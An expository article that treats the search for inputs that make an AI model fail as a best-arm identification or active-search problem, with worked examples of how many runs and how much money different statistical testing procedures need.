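# Finding failure cases with few evaluations: best-arm identification and active search as models of testing

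## Testing a model as a search for bad cases

Best-arm identification and active search are two mathematical models of searching when each trial costs money. In best-arm identification, a person tries out options of unknown quality to identify the best one. In active search, a person inspects a large pool one item at a time to find as many items of a rare kind as the budget allows. Both also describe a common problem in testing AI models. A tester wants to find at least one input that makes a model fail, but expects very few of the many possible inputs to do so and can afford to try only some of them.

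### Cases, runs and failure rates

A case is one input or scenario on which the tester can run the model, such as a single question or a request to change a flight, with a simulated customer and booking system. A run is one execution of the model on one case, followed by a verdict of pass or fail. The grader is the person, program or model that gives the verdict.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a case can pass five times and fail the sixth. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) therefore gives each prompt its own probability of failure and treats each verdict as the toss of a coin with that bias. This probability, the case's failure rate, applies to one version of the model, one set of sampling settings and one grader, and may shift if any of them changes.

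A bad case is one whose failure rate exceeds a threshold the tester sets. The prevalence α is the share of all cases that are bad, so if m of n cases are bad, α = m/n.

Suppose a tester has 10,000 scenarios, of which 20 are bad and each fail in 30% of runs. For simplicity, the other 9,980 never fail, so any failure-rate threshold below 30% picks out the same 20. The prevalence of bad scenarios is 0.2%. If the tester runs every scenario once, about six runs will fail (20 × 0.3) and about 14 bad scenarios will pass. The average failure rate over the whole set is 0.06%.

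### Why runs are scarce

Ten thousand runs can be cheap or very expensive, depending on what each run involves. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 77 long computer tasks, such as repairing a broken scientific analysis. On average, a task took 94 minutes of model time and cost about $48 at list prices. With GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, a task cost about $397, and running all 77 once cost $30,581. At those prices, running the 10,000 scenarios once would cost about $480,000 for an average model and about $4 million for GPT-6 Astra, and would turn up six failures.

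Many tests are far cheaper, and a clever search helps mainly when tests are expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one large comparison of agents at about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or less than two dollars each, though repeating everything eight times would cost roughly $320,000. Cost hardly limits testing with short prompts and small models. For example, Broadwater and Broadwater were able to collect 150 answers to each of 5,694 prompts.

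Grading also takes time and money. For *GDPval* (2025), a test built from real professional work, experts took over an hour on average to make each comparison of finished pieces. An automated grader was faster and cheaper, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts themselves. The automated grader that Broadwater and Broadwater used matched a human on 80% of 200 responses.

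Grading mistakes hurt a search for rare failures more than those percentages suggest. If a grader wrongly fails one good run in a hundred, running all 10,000 scenarios once produces about 100 false alarms alongside the six real failures.

### What an average leaves out

Random sampling works well for measuring how often a model misbehaves overall. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed the openings of real ChatGPT conversations through new models and had graders count the misbehaviour. Their predicted rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale) with the rates they measured after release. But they also point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about one in ten). Widely used models answer billions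 of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), while evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands. A failure too rare to show up in any test set can therefore still happen daily.

An accurate average failure rate does not identify which prompts fail. When Broadwater and Broadwater tested Gemma 3n E4B, a small Google model, 0.63% of answers were unsafe, both with five answers per prompt and with 150. But the number of prompts that had produced at least one unsafe answer rose from 84 to 290. Some of the 290 may be the grader's errors, but five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the average and still missed most of the prompts that could fail.

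### What the tester learns from a run

The posterior is the set of probabilities the tester assigns given the results so far. Suppose the tester knows that 20 of the 10,000 scenarios are bad but not which ones. Before any runs, each scenario has a 1 in 500 chance of being bad. A bad scenario produces no failures in five runs 17% of the time (0.7 to the fifth power), so five clean runs lower the chance to about 1 in 3,000. A single failure raises it to certainty if the grader is right.

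The starting assumption about failure rates matters a good deal. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Chowdhury, 2026) tested an airline-booking agent on 70 scenarios. One of its methods first treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so after five runs without a failure, the expected failure rate is still one in seven. This did little harm there, because 46 of the 70 scenarios failed at least once, but it would badly mislead a tester whose bad cases are one in 500.

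To say how many runs it takes to tell two failure rates apart, theorists use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how fast samples from one distribution reveal that they do not come from another. For a case with true failure rate *p* and a rival guess *q*, it is

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

The divergence is the average amount per run by which the logarithm of the odds moves towards the truth. Suppose a scenario fails 30% of the time and the tester wonders whether the rate is only 10%. The divergence is then 0.3 ln 3 + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.154. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so a tester who starts from even odds needs about 30 runs to reach odds of 100 to 1. If the rival guess is 20%, which is half as far from the true rate, the divergence falls to 0.028 and the same confidence takes over 160 runs, more than five times as many.

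### Two models of the search

Best-arm identification is a problem from bandit theory, which is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In testing, each case is an arm and each run is a pull. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) defines the problem with K arms, each a probability distribution with an unknown mean. At each step the tester picks an arm and receives an independent draw from it. A procedure consists of a sampling rule, which picks the next arm based on past results, a stopping rule, which ends the sampling, and a recommendation rule, which names the answer. An arm's mean is the case's failure rate, so the best arm is the case that fails most often.

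Best-arm identification has two versions. With fixed confidence, the tester sets a permitted probability of error δ, say 5%, and wants to reach it with as few runs as possible. The expected number of runs is called the sample complexity. With fixed budget, the tester has a given number of runs, say 500, and wants the smallest possible chance of naming the wrong arm. Only the final answer counts in both versions, whereas in the older bandit problem a gambler wants to win as much as possible along the way. Some work on AI testing has the gambler's objective. Maji and Chowdhury add up all the failures a method produces, weighted by severity, so a scenario already known to be bad adds to the total each time it fails, even though these repeated failures are of no use to a tester who needs only one confirmed bad case.

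*Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2018) defines active search over a finite pool of n items, a rare subset of which are targets. The searcher can query an expensive oracle to learn whether any item is a target, and the score is the number of targets found within a budget of T queries. The searcher also needs a model that gives the posterior probability that each untried item is a target. Even with those probabilities, the best order of queries is hard to work out.

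Statisticians have studied best-arm identification since the 1950s, at first under the name "ranking and identification". Early procedures sampled all the options equally. Active search is much newer. In *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (2012), Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues trace it to their own work of 2011 and list fraud detection and drug discovery among its uses.

| | Best-arm identification | Active search |
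|---|---|---|
| Result of one query | A random draw | Usually a definite yes or no |
| Asking again about the same case | Sharpens the estimate | Adds nothing |
| Link between cases | None: results on one case say nothing about another | A probability model connects them |
| Aim | Name the arm with the highest mean | Find as many targets as possible |
| Limit | A permitted error or a number of draws | A number of queries |

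Neither column fits the testing of AI models exactly. Running a language model on a single case is like pulling an arm, because the result is noisy and the run can be repeated. The tester has no oracle to reveal whether a case is bad, and even several clean runs can miss a failure. Broadwater and Broadwater report that of the 5,610 prompts on which Gemma gave five clean answers, 214 produced an unsafe one in the longer test. A tester can approximate an oracle by repeating each case, since ten runs have a 97% chance of exposing a case that fails 30% of the time, but the search then takes ten times as many runs.

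The collection of cases, on the other hand, looks more like the pool in active search. Prompts on similar subjects tend to fail together, so treating cases as independent throws information away. A tester who does so has to try each of the 10,000 scenarios at least once before calling any of them the worst. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes a method that avoids this assumption. It starts with results from a stand-in that takes fewer resources to run than the system under test, then corrects them using a limited number of runs on the real system. The method reportedly found up to twice as many failures as its strongest rival on the same budget.

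Best-arm identification and active search also have different aims. Kaufmann and colleagues assume that one arm is strictly better than the rest. If 20 scenarios tie for worst, each failing 30% of the time, that assumption doesn't hold, and the tester would be content with any of them. Active search counts all 20, which is more than a tester needs for a single example but about right for finding out how many different things can go wrong.

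### What to treat as an arm

Before using either model, the tester has to decide what an arm is. The obvious choice is a single case, but an arm can be anything that has an average failure rate and that the tester can sample repeatedly.

When each arm is a single scenario, a developer can rerun one that failed, see it fail again and check whether a repair has worked. But there are then very many arms with few runs on each, and a list of bad scenarios does not by itself show what they have in common. With so few runs, a scenario with no recorded failures may still fail sometimes. In Maji and Chowdhury's collection, 24 of the 70 scenarios never failed, but there were only 6 to 17 runs per scenario, and a scenario with a 10% failure rate is more likely than not to pass six runs in a row.

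The tester can instead group cases into families and treat each family as an arm, drawing a random member for every run. Suppose the 10,000 scenarios fall into 100 families of 100, so there are only 100 arms to compare. If all 20 bad scenarios belong to one family, 6% of that family's runs fail. If they belong to 20 different families, each of those families fails in 0.3% of its runs and is hard to tell from a family that never fails. Grouping therefore helps when the tester has correctly guessed what the failures have in common, since a wrong guess scatters the bad scenarios among families that rarely fail.

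Finding a model's worst-performing subgroup is a well-studied problem of this kind. *An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems* (Ha, 2022) defines subgroups by combinations of attributes, such as sex, race and marital status. The number of subgroups is the product of the number of values for each attribute, so four attributes with five values each make 625 subgroups. Checking them all with 50 labelled examples each takes 31,250 labels. Ha instead measures a few subgroups and fits a Gaussian process, a probability model over functions, to predict the score of an untried subgroup from the scores of similar ones. These predictions determine which subgroup to measure next.

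This method found the worst subgroup after about 100 subgroup measurements on census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and after 50 to 70 on bicycle-rental data. Random and exhaustive search both needed many more. The systems under test were small, conventional predictors, and each measurement required a batch of labels, so the result is better evidence for the value of linking subgroups than for how many evaluations or labels it would take to test a large language model.

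A tester may not need to find the worst subgroup. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) addresses the weaker question of whether any subgroup above a minimum size performs below a set standard. The auditor can answer yes without identifying the worst subgroup or estimating its accuracy. But the audit can miss small clusters of failures. If the minimum size is 1% of the data, or 100 of the 10,000 scenarios, a cluster of 20 bad scenarios counts only as part of a larger group, and only if that group's average falls below the standard.

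An arm can also be a person, a program or a prompted model that writes new scenarios. Each pull then produces a new case and runs the tested model on it, so the tester doesn't need a fixed list of cases and has only a few arms to compare. Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries at a time asking for instructions to make dangerous substances. They report that their forecasts can help divide computing power among several models that write such queries.

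The average failure rate is a poor guide to which generator should get more evaluations. Suppose every case from generator A fails in 1% of runs, while generator B writes one case in a hundred that fails half the time and 99 that never fail. A has the higher average, 1% against 0.5%, so a procedure for finding the best arm would choose A. But if the tester counts a case as bad only when it fails in at least 10% of runs, only B produces bad cases. For this reason, Jones and colleagues look at the highest failure rates among a generator's queries and at how those rates rise as it writes more queries.

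Failure rates measured on a generator's output may also differ from those in ordinary use when the scenarios were written to provoke trouble, since ordinary users may seldom or never create the same conditions. Researchers at Anthropic write simulated deployments in which a failure would do harm, run models through them with an auditing tool called Petri, and read the transcripts by hand. They describe their frequency figures as a rough ballpark.

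## Finding the worst case of all

The most demanding goal a tester can set is to name the case that fails most often, because the tester has to find that case and also show that every other case fails less often.

### Why close rivals are expensive

Suppose a tester has eight scenarios and doesn't know how often each one fails. A fails in 50% of runs, B in 30%, C and D in 20% each, and E, F, G and H in 10% each. A scenario's gap is the highest failure rate minus its own, so B has a gap of 0.2, C and D have gaps of 0.3, and the last four have gaps of 0.4.

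After n runs of a scenario, the observed failure rate typically differs from the true rate by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. To tell which of two scenarios fails more often, the tester has to bring the error below about half the gap between their failure rates. The number of runs needed therefore grows as 1/gap².

The permitted probability of error, δ, has a much weaker effect on the number of runs needed. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the chance that a rate observed after n runs is too high by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²), and the same bound holds for a rate that is too low. Setting ε to half the gap Δ gives exp(−nΔ²/2), which shrinks exponentially as n grows, so making the risk ten times smaller takes a fixed number of extra runs.

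A comes out on top as long as its own observed rate is not too low by half its gap to B, and no other rate is too high by half its own gap. That leaves eight things that can go wrong. Allowing each a chance of δ/8 and solving for n gives

n = (2/Δ²) ln(8/δ).

A needs as many runs as its closest rival. For δ = 5%, the formula gives 254 runs each for A and B, 113 each for C and D, and 63 each for the other four, or about 990 in total. Giving every scenario 254 runs would take about 2,030. For K cases the total is

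2 ln(K/δ) × (sum over cases of 1/Δ²),

which is the usual rule of thumb: the cost scales as the sum of 1/gap², times log(1/δ).

The tester cannot plan these numbers in advance, since the gaps are unknown. Chen and Li (2016), in *Open Problem*, describe a procedure that works in rounds instead. Round r is meant to remove the cases whose gap is about 2⁻ʳ, and the procedure divides the permitted error δ among the rounds. Smaller gaps take more rounds, which adds a term of ln ln(1/Δ) to ln(1/δ). For a gap Δ of 0.001 the extra term is 1.9, while ln(1/δ) is 3.0 if the permitted error is 5%. When the gaps fall into a few groups of similar size, a procedure that Chen and Li designed needs the extra term only for the closest rival.

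### The least any procedure can spend

Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, found a sharper limit, which one can picture as a contest. The tester chooses a split of the runs, giving each case a a share wₐ. An opponent who knows the split then invents an alternative, meaning another set of failure rates λ in which a different case is the worst. The score is the average evidence per run against the alternative,

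Σ wₐ d(μₐ, λₐ),

where μₐ is the true failure rate of case a and d is the KL divergence. The tester wants a high score and the opponent wants a low one. If both play as well as possible and the score is 1/T\*, then any procedure that keeps its error below δ for every set of failure rates needs, on average, at least

T\* × kl(δ, 1 − δ)

runs. The last factor is the KL divergence between coins with biases δ and 1 − δ. It is 2.65 for δ = 5% and 4.50 for δ = 1%.

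The limit follows from how a reliable procedure must behave. It names A at least 95% of the time when A is the worst, and at most 5% of the time under any alternative where it isn't. To do both, it needs data that distinguish the two situations, which requires at least kl(δ, 1 − δ) of evidence. This holds for every alternative, including the one hardest to distinguish from the true situation.

The opponent does best by changing only two failure rates, lowering A's and raising one rival's until both equal their average, weighted by each one's share of the runs. The tester does best by dividing the runs so that every rival is equally hard to confuse with A. For the eight scenarios, A gets about 34% of the runs, B 32%, C and D 9% each, and the other four 4% each. T\* is then about 73, so at 95% confidence no procedure can average fewer than about 190 runs.

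Garivier and Kaufmann also show how accurate the gap rule is. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², T\* lies between the sum of 2σ²/Δ² and twice that sum. A pass-or-fail verdict has a variance of at most 1/4, and setting σ² to 1/4 gives a range of 49 to 97 for the eight scenarios.

### Successive elimination

The oldest of the adaptive procedures drops cases one after another. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to a 1964 paper by Paulson. It works as follows:

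1. Start with every case in the race.
2. Run each remaining case once.
3. Drop any case for which the evidence that the current leader fails more often has passed a threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one case remains.

One version that Garivier and Kaufmann tested measures the evidence with KL divergences. After r rounds, it takes the midpoint between the observed rates of the leader and the rival, adds the divergences of the two rates from that midpoint, and multiplies the sum by r. For pass-or-fail results, they prove that a threshold of ln(2t(K − 1)/δ) keeps the chance of error below δ, where t is the total number of runs so far. The threshold rises with t because the tester checks after every round, and each check is another chance to be misled.

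Suppose the observed rates in the eight scenarios match the true ones. At 95% confidence, the tester drops E, F, G and H after about 58 rounds, C and D after about 120, and B after about 300. The whole search takes about 1,070 runs, a third of them after only A and B remain.

Successive elimination has one built-in inefficiency. The last two cases always receive equal numbers of runs, even when the best split is unequal.

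### Sequential halving

Sequential halving suits a tester with a fixed budget. According to *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025), Karnin proposed it and proved it almost optimal. With K cases, the tester divides the budget equally among log₂ K rounds. In each round, the tester runs every remaining case equally often, then discards the half with the fewest failures.

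With eight scenarios there are three rounds. A budget of 240 runs allows 80 per round, and a typical search might go like this:

| Round | Runs per scenario | Failures | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | A 4, B 3, C 3, E 2, D 1, F 1, H 1, G 0 | A, B, C, E |
| 2 | 20 | A 11, B 5, C 4, E 2 | A, B |
| 3 | 40 | A 19, B 13 | A |

The first round eliminated D and kept E, although D fails twice as often. Such mistakes don't matter as long as A survives. The largest risk comes in the last round, where B has about a 3% chance of beating A. If the tester had instead given all eight scenarios 30 runs each, that chance would have been about 5%.

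The tester ends up with an answer but no guarantee that it is correct. The 3% figure depends on the true failure rates, which the tester doesn't know. Without the need for a guarantee, 240 runs can be enough here, while successive elimination takes over 1,000 because it has to continue until the results justify the answer.

Halving works less well when failures are rare in a large collection of scenarios. In the earlier example, 20 of the 10,000 scenarios each fail in 30% of runs, and halving takes 14 rounds. Even one run per scenario in the first round requires a total budget of about 140,000 runs. About six scenarios fail in that round and nearly all the others tie at zero, so the tester fills the remaining places in the next round at random. Each of the roughly 14 bad scenarios that happened to pass has an even chance of being eliminated.

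### Track-and-Stop

Track-and-Stop, which Garivier and Kaufmann designed to reach their own lower limit, tries to follow the best split without knowing it beforehand:

1. Estimate every failure rate from the results so far.
2. Solve the contest as if the estimates were correct, which gives a target share for each case.
3. Run the case that is furthest behind its target. If any case has had fewer than roughly √t runs, run the least-tried case first.
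4. Stop when the evidence separating the leader from its closest rival passes the threshold, and name the leader.

The forced runs in step 3 protect against bad luck at the start. Without them, if A happened to pass its first few runs, the tester might rarely run it again and never find the mistake.

As δ approaches zero, the average number of runs approaches the lower limit for every set of failure rates. At ordinary confidence levels, the average can be far above the limit. In the example with eight scenarios, the proven threshold rises to about 12.4 by the end of the search, while the corresponding value in the lower limit is 2.65, so Track-and-Stop needs roughly 900 runs instead of 190. Garivier and Kaufmann suggest a lower threshold, ln((ln t + 1)/δ), which would reduce the number to about 360. They had not proved that this threshold was safe, but it was still overcautious in their simulations.

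In simulations at 90% confidence with four arms at 50%, 45%, 43% and 40%, Track-and-Stop took about 4,000 draws, the KL version of elimination took 4,516, and an older version based on separate confidence intervals took 9,590. Much of the saving over the older version therefore comes from a better test for dropping a case. With one arm at 30% and four between 18% and 21%, Track-and-Stop took about 1,400 draws and the two elimination methods took more than 3,000 each. For a tester who wants a simple method, elimination needs only slightly more draws than Track-and-Stop when two cases are well ahead of the rest, but the gap is larger when one case is clearly ahead of several similar ones.

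### What theory can promise for a fixed budget

For fixed confidence and very small δ, the lower limit can't be improved, because Track-and-Stop reaches it on every problem. Theorists long hoped for a similar formula for fixed budgets. With a fixed budget of T, the probability of error shrinks roughly as exp(−T/H), where H measures how hard the problem is.

An early procedure called successive rejects, which drops one case at a time, has a guarantee of this form, but with H multiplied by about log K. In this guarantee, hardness is the largest value of i/Δᵢ², where Δᵢ is the gap of the i-th worst case. For the eight scenarios, it is 50. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that the log K factor is unavoidable on some problems when the tester does not know the hardness in advance. Testing with fixed confidence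 avoids this factor because it ends sooner on an easy problem.

Qin (2022), in *Open Problem*, asked whether an exact formula exists for fixed budgets. One candidate was the fixed-confidence formula, and another was the error rate of a "static oracle", an imaginary tester who knows all the failure rates and fixes the best shares of the budget in advance. Both are correct for two Gaussian arms with known variances, but neither is correct in general. Degenne (2023), in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, then showed that if a formula exists, it must be the static oracle's, and that no single procedure can match the oracle on every problem, even with two pass-or-fail arms. For Gaussian arms of equal variance, Degenne's argument applies only with at least e^(80/3) arms, about 380 billion.

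*Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (Goldberger, July 2026) closed that gap with a proof for three or more arms, for both pass-or-fail and Gaussian results. The proof starts from one set of averages and changes it in several ways, each making a different arm the best. Detecting each change takes runs on different arms, so no single way of dividing the runs among the arms can be good for all the changes.

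For every procedure, there is therefore some problem with K arms on which its error shrinks more slowly than the static oracle's, by a factor of at least 1 + ln(K)/8. Goldberger's more exact expression gives a factor of 1.67 for eight arms and more than seven for 10,000. The procedure would need that many times as many runs as the oracle to reach the same very small error. These worst cases have gaps of very different sizes, and a tester may never meet one.

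Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026) published a more encouraging result a few months earlier. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* shows how to turn any good fixed-confidence procedure into a fixed-budget one that performs as well up to logarithmic factors. Suppose the tester has 2,400 runs for eight cases. The method divides them into eight stages of 300. In the first stage, the tester runs the fixed-confidence procedure with an error limit of 1 in 2¹²⁸ and stops it if it has not finished after 300 runs. The exponent halves at each later stage, so the error limit in the last stage is one half. The tester accepts the answer from the first stage in which the procedure finishes, because that stage has the strictest error limit the budget allows.

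This is consistent with Goldberger's proof, because the method ignores logarithmic factors and Goldberger's penalty is logarithmic. For practical purposes, a fixed budget is about as good as fixed confidence, but no procedure is best for every problem.

Theorists have not settled on what to aim for instead. Procedures with the best possible worst-case guarantee exist, but Goldberger describes them as computationally intractable. Another approach is to look for procedures that never do worse than an equal split and sometimes do better. Imbens and colleagues built one in 2025 for three or more Gaussian arms of equal variance. Wang and colleagues had shown in 2024 that no such procedure exists for two pass-or-fail arms.

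### When failures are rare

Suppose one scenario fails in 0.2% of runs and another in 0.1%. The first produces a failure after 500 runs on average. A tester who splits runs equally between the two needs about 31,000 in total to show with 95% confidence that the first is worse, according to Garivier and Kaufmann's limit. The best split, 47% to 53%, reduces that total by less than 1%.

In those 31,000 runs, the tester would see about 31 failures in one scenario and 16 in the other. Distinguishing a failure rate from one half as large takes roughly 47 failures in total, however rare failures are. Distinguishing rates of 2% and 1% therefore takes about 3,100 runs, a tenth as many.

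The simple gap rule greatly overestimates the number of runs needed when failures are rare. With a gap of 0.001, the formula based on Hoeffding's inequality gives more than 7 million runs for each scenario, because it allows for the largest possible variance, 0.25, which occurs when a scenario fails half the time. A scenario that fails in 0.15% of runs has a variance of only 0.0015. Kaufmann and colleagues accordingly treat the sum of 1/gap² as an approximation to a bound based on KL divergence. For rare failures, a tester can get a better estimate by using the divergence itself or multiplying 1/gap² by the variance.

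A fallible grader removes much of this advantage. If it wrongly fails 1% of good runs, the observed failure rates become about 1.2% and 1.1%, and the comparison takes around 245,000 runs.

The divergence also becomes simpler when failures are rare. The number of failures in many runs then follows almost exactly a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of failures. For two small rates *p* and *q*, the divergence is approximately

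*p* ln(*p*/*q*) − *p* + *q*.

In the example of 0.2% and 0.1%, this changes the required number of runs by less than 1%.

Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja (2023), in *Best Arm Identification in Rare Events*, used the approximation to speed up Track-and-Stop. Their intended use was online advertising, where few people click and fewer buy, but a sale can bring in a lot of money. Track-and-Stop solves its contest repeatedly, mostly after runs in which nothing happened, and the Poisson version is much easier to solve. In simulations with three to five arms at 99% confidence, they report that their method ran 6 to 12 times faster and used 1% to 13% more samples. In one setting, the computing time fell from 620 seconds to 52, while the average number of samples rose from 930,000 to 980,000.

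Using 50,000 extra samples to save ten minutes of computing makes sense when samples are almost free, as page views are. For someone testing AI models, the extra runs usually cost far more than the computing they save. The formula is still useful for planning. The method also allows rewards of different sizes, so it could handle failures weighted by severity.

### Choosing the safest design

Sometimes the tester wants the arm that fails least, for example when choosing between versions of a system. In *Selecting the Safest Design in Rare Event Settings*, Bhattacharjee and Juneja study this problem for simulated systems such as power plants and electrical grids, where failures are rare and disastrous.

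They give the example of three designs with failure probabilities of 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 billion. After some tens of thousands of runs of each, the first design has failed often enough to rule it out. After a few million runs, the second has failed too, and the third has not. The tester can then choose the third without ever seeing it fail, after millions of runs rather than billions. The number of runs needed depends on the failure rate of the second-safest design.

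The best split under their formulas is about 63% of runs for the safest design, 37% for the second-safest, and almost none for the least safe. Identifying the safest design with 95% confidence takes at least about 7 million runs. Identifying the worst of the three would take only about 119,000, because its failures show up much sooner.

The theoretical split can give clearly unsafe designs so few runs that the tester would expect less than one failure, which is too little to estimate anything. Bhattacharjee and Juneja therefore make the batches ten times larger at each step until failures appear, and drop a design once the evidence against it passes a threshold. If a design has failed more than 20 times, they pause it until the final stage. Their method also gives fewer runs to designs that need more resources per run.

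### When the worst case is worth finding

A tester needs to know the worst case when a decision depends on how the cases rank. A developer with time to repair one family of scenarios wants the family that fails most, and a company choosing between three safeguards wants the one that fails least. Both choices involve few arms, and picking the wrong one has real consequences.

Choosing several things to fix can take many more evaluations than choosing one. Kaufmann and colleagues also define the problem of finding the m worst arms, where the difficulty depends on each arm's distance from the boundary between the m worst and the rest. For the eight scenarios, the sum of 1/gap² rises from 97 for finding the single worst to 411 for finding the worst two, because the tester now has to separate B from C and D, which are only 10 percentage points away.

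The strict goal wastes the most runs on near-ties. Telling a scenario that fails 31% of the time from one that fails 30% takes about 45,000 runs at 95% confidence, and a developer would want to repair both anyway. The usual remedy is to accept any case whose failure rate is within some tolerance of the highest. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, either scenario would do, and the tester need not compare them further. This relaxation began in the fixed-confidence setting, and *Box Thirding* (2026) describes recent work that extends it to fixed budgets.

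Finding the worst case is also wasteful for a tester who needs only one confirmed failure. Li and colleagues reported a cost of $48 per run for long computer tasks. At that price, seeing a scenario with a 0.2% failure rate fail once would take 500 runs on average and cost $24,000. Proving that it fails more often than a scenario with a 0.1% rate would cost about $1.5 million.

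## Finding any one bad case, or showing there is none

Most testers need one confirmed bad case, or good grounds to report that there is none. Either way, the tester compares each case with a fixed threshold, so near-ties between cases no longer matter. The results below apply to a finite list of independent cases.

### When one run settles the matter

Suppose first that a single run shows for certain whether a case is bad. If m of the n cases are bad, a tester who tries them in random order reaches the first bad one after an average of

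(n + 1)/(m + 1)

tries. In a list of 10,000 with 20 bad cases, the bad ones cut the 9,980 harmless ones into 21 stretches. Each stretch is about 475 cases long on average, and the first bad case comes right after the first stretch, at about try 476. If the list contains only one bad case, the average is about 5,000.

The actual number varies a lot around that average. To have a 95% chance of reaching one of the 20 bad cases, the tester needs about 1,390 tries. If there is only one bad case, the tester needs 9,500.

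No adaptive rule can beat testing the cases in random order unless there is information that links the cases or makes some more likely to be bad than others. Without it, a clean result rules out one case but doesn't help choose the next, because the rest are still equally likely to be bad. Shuffling still matters because the bad cases may be grouped at the end of the list.

To be certain there is no bad case, the tester has to try all 10,000. If there is exactly one, stopping at 9,500 leaves a 5% chance of missing it.

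### Finding a bad case and proving that it is bad

When runs are noisy, the tester has to find a bad case and also collect enough evidence that it is bad. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson (2019), in *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms*, treat these as separate requirements. (In bandit theory, a "good arm" is whatever the search is for, so here it means a bad case.) The verifiable sample complexity is the number of runs a procedure needs before it can stop and name a good arm with a guarantee. The unverifiable sample complexity is the number of runs after which the procedure's guess is right and stays right, though the tester can't tell that this point has passed.

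They illustrate the difference with a row of positions, each holding a 1 or a 0. If all the 1s come first, binary search finds where they end in a row of 10,000 after at most 14 looks, but checking that all the 1s come first takes 10,000.

The same thing happens when a tester wants a case whose failure rate is close to the highest. To prove that a case qualifies, the tester has to run every case at least once, because an untried one could have a much higher failure rate. A tester who only needs a good guess can pick about n/m of the n cases at random, since these will probably include one of the m that qualify.

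Katz-Samuels and Jamieson also prove that this n/m scaling is unavoidable. Their theorem assumes Gaussian noise with variance 1 and averages over every possible order of the list. To name one of the m best arms with an error probability below 1/16, any procedure needs at least

(1/64) × [(1/m) × (sum over the other arms of 1/gap²) − (the largest term in that sum)]

runs, where each gap is the distance from the best arm. If m arms all lead the rest by ε, this is roughly n/m times 1/ε², apart from the constant. For 20 bad cases in 10,000, n/m is 500, close to the 476 tries needed when every answer is definite.

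The proof compares the original list of arms with one in which the m good arms have swapped places with m others. Until the tester has run these arms about 1/gap² times, the two lists look alike, so the tester has no reason to favour the right group. The other arms form about n/m − 1 separate groups of m, and each group needs some runs.

A tester who doesn't know m can't tell how many cases to pick. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson therefore open random subsets of 2 cases, then 4, then 8 and so on, called brackets, and run cases from each in turn. One of the brackets will probably contain a bad case, and the rarer bad cases are, the larger that bracket will need to be.

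They tested the method by simulating votes in a *New Yorker* caption contest from December 2018. Readers had rated 9,061 captions for one cartoon, with about 155 ratings per caption, and the share who found a caption at least somewhat funny served as its true mean. They compared the method with LUCB, a strong procedure that searches the whole list and can certify its answer. For a wide range of tolerances, the bracket method settled on a near-best caption several orders of magnitude sooner than LUCB, which needed several million votes to certify a caption within about 32 percentage points of the best. The bracket method as tested also dropped unpromising brackets. This step could discard a good bracket, and the proofs about speed do not cover it.

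A second simulation was closer to the tester's problem because it used a known threshold. It drew on measurements of 13,071 fruit-fly genes, about 97% of which seemed not to affect how well a virus multiplied. Here too, the bracket method made discoveries much sooner than a method that searched the full list.

If the threshold for a bad case is known, say failure in more than 5% of runs, the tester can prove that a case is bad by running that case alone. Proving that it is the worst would also require comparing it with all the others.

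### What finding and clearing cost

Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, study how many samples it takes to decide whether the lowest of several means lies below a threshold. If each mean is a case's pass rate, this amounts to asking whether any case fails too often. Let *d* be the KL divergence between a case's failure rate and the threshold. Any test that keeps its error below δ needs, on average, at least

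- kl(δ, 1 − δ) × 1/*d* for the worst case, if there is a bad case
- kl(δ, 1 − δ) × the sum of 1/*d* over all cases, if there is none.

The first factor is the same as in the limit for naming the worst case, 2.65 at 95% confidence.

Suppose a tester has 100 cases and a failure-rate threshold of 5%. For a case that fails in 30% of runs, *d* is 0.324, so proving it bad takes about 8 runs (2.65/0.324). If instead all 100 cases fail in 1% of runs, *d* is 0.0247 for each. Showing that one case is not bad then takes about 107 runs, and showing it for all 100 takes about 10,700. At $48 a run, the average for the long computer tasks described earlier, proving the one case bad costs about $400, while showing that none of the 100 is bad costs more than $500,000.

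Showing that there is no bad case takes many more runs than finding one, because the tester can stop at the first bad case but otherwise has to check them all. When a list of 100 cases is clean, the tester has to rule out 100 alternatives, each with a different case at the threshold. Only runs on that case help rule out the alternative.

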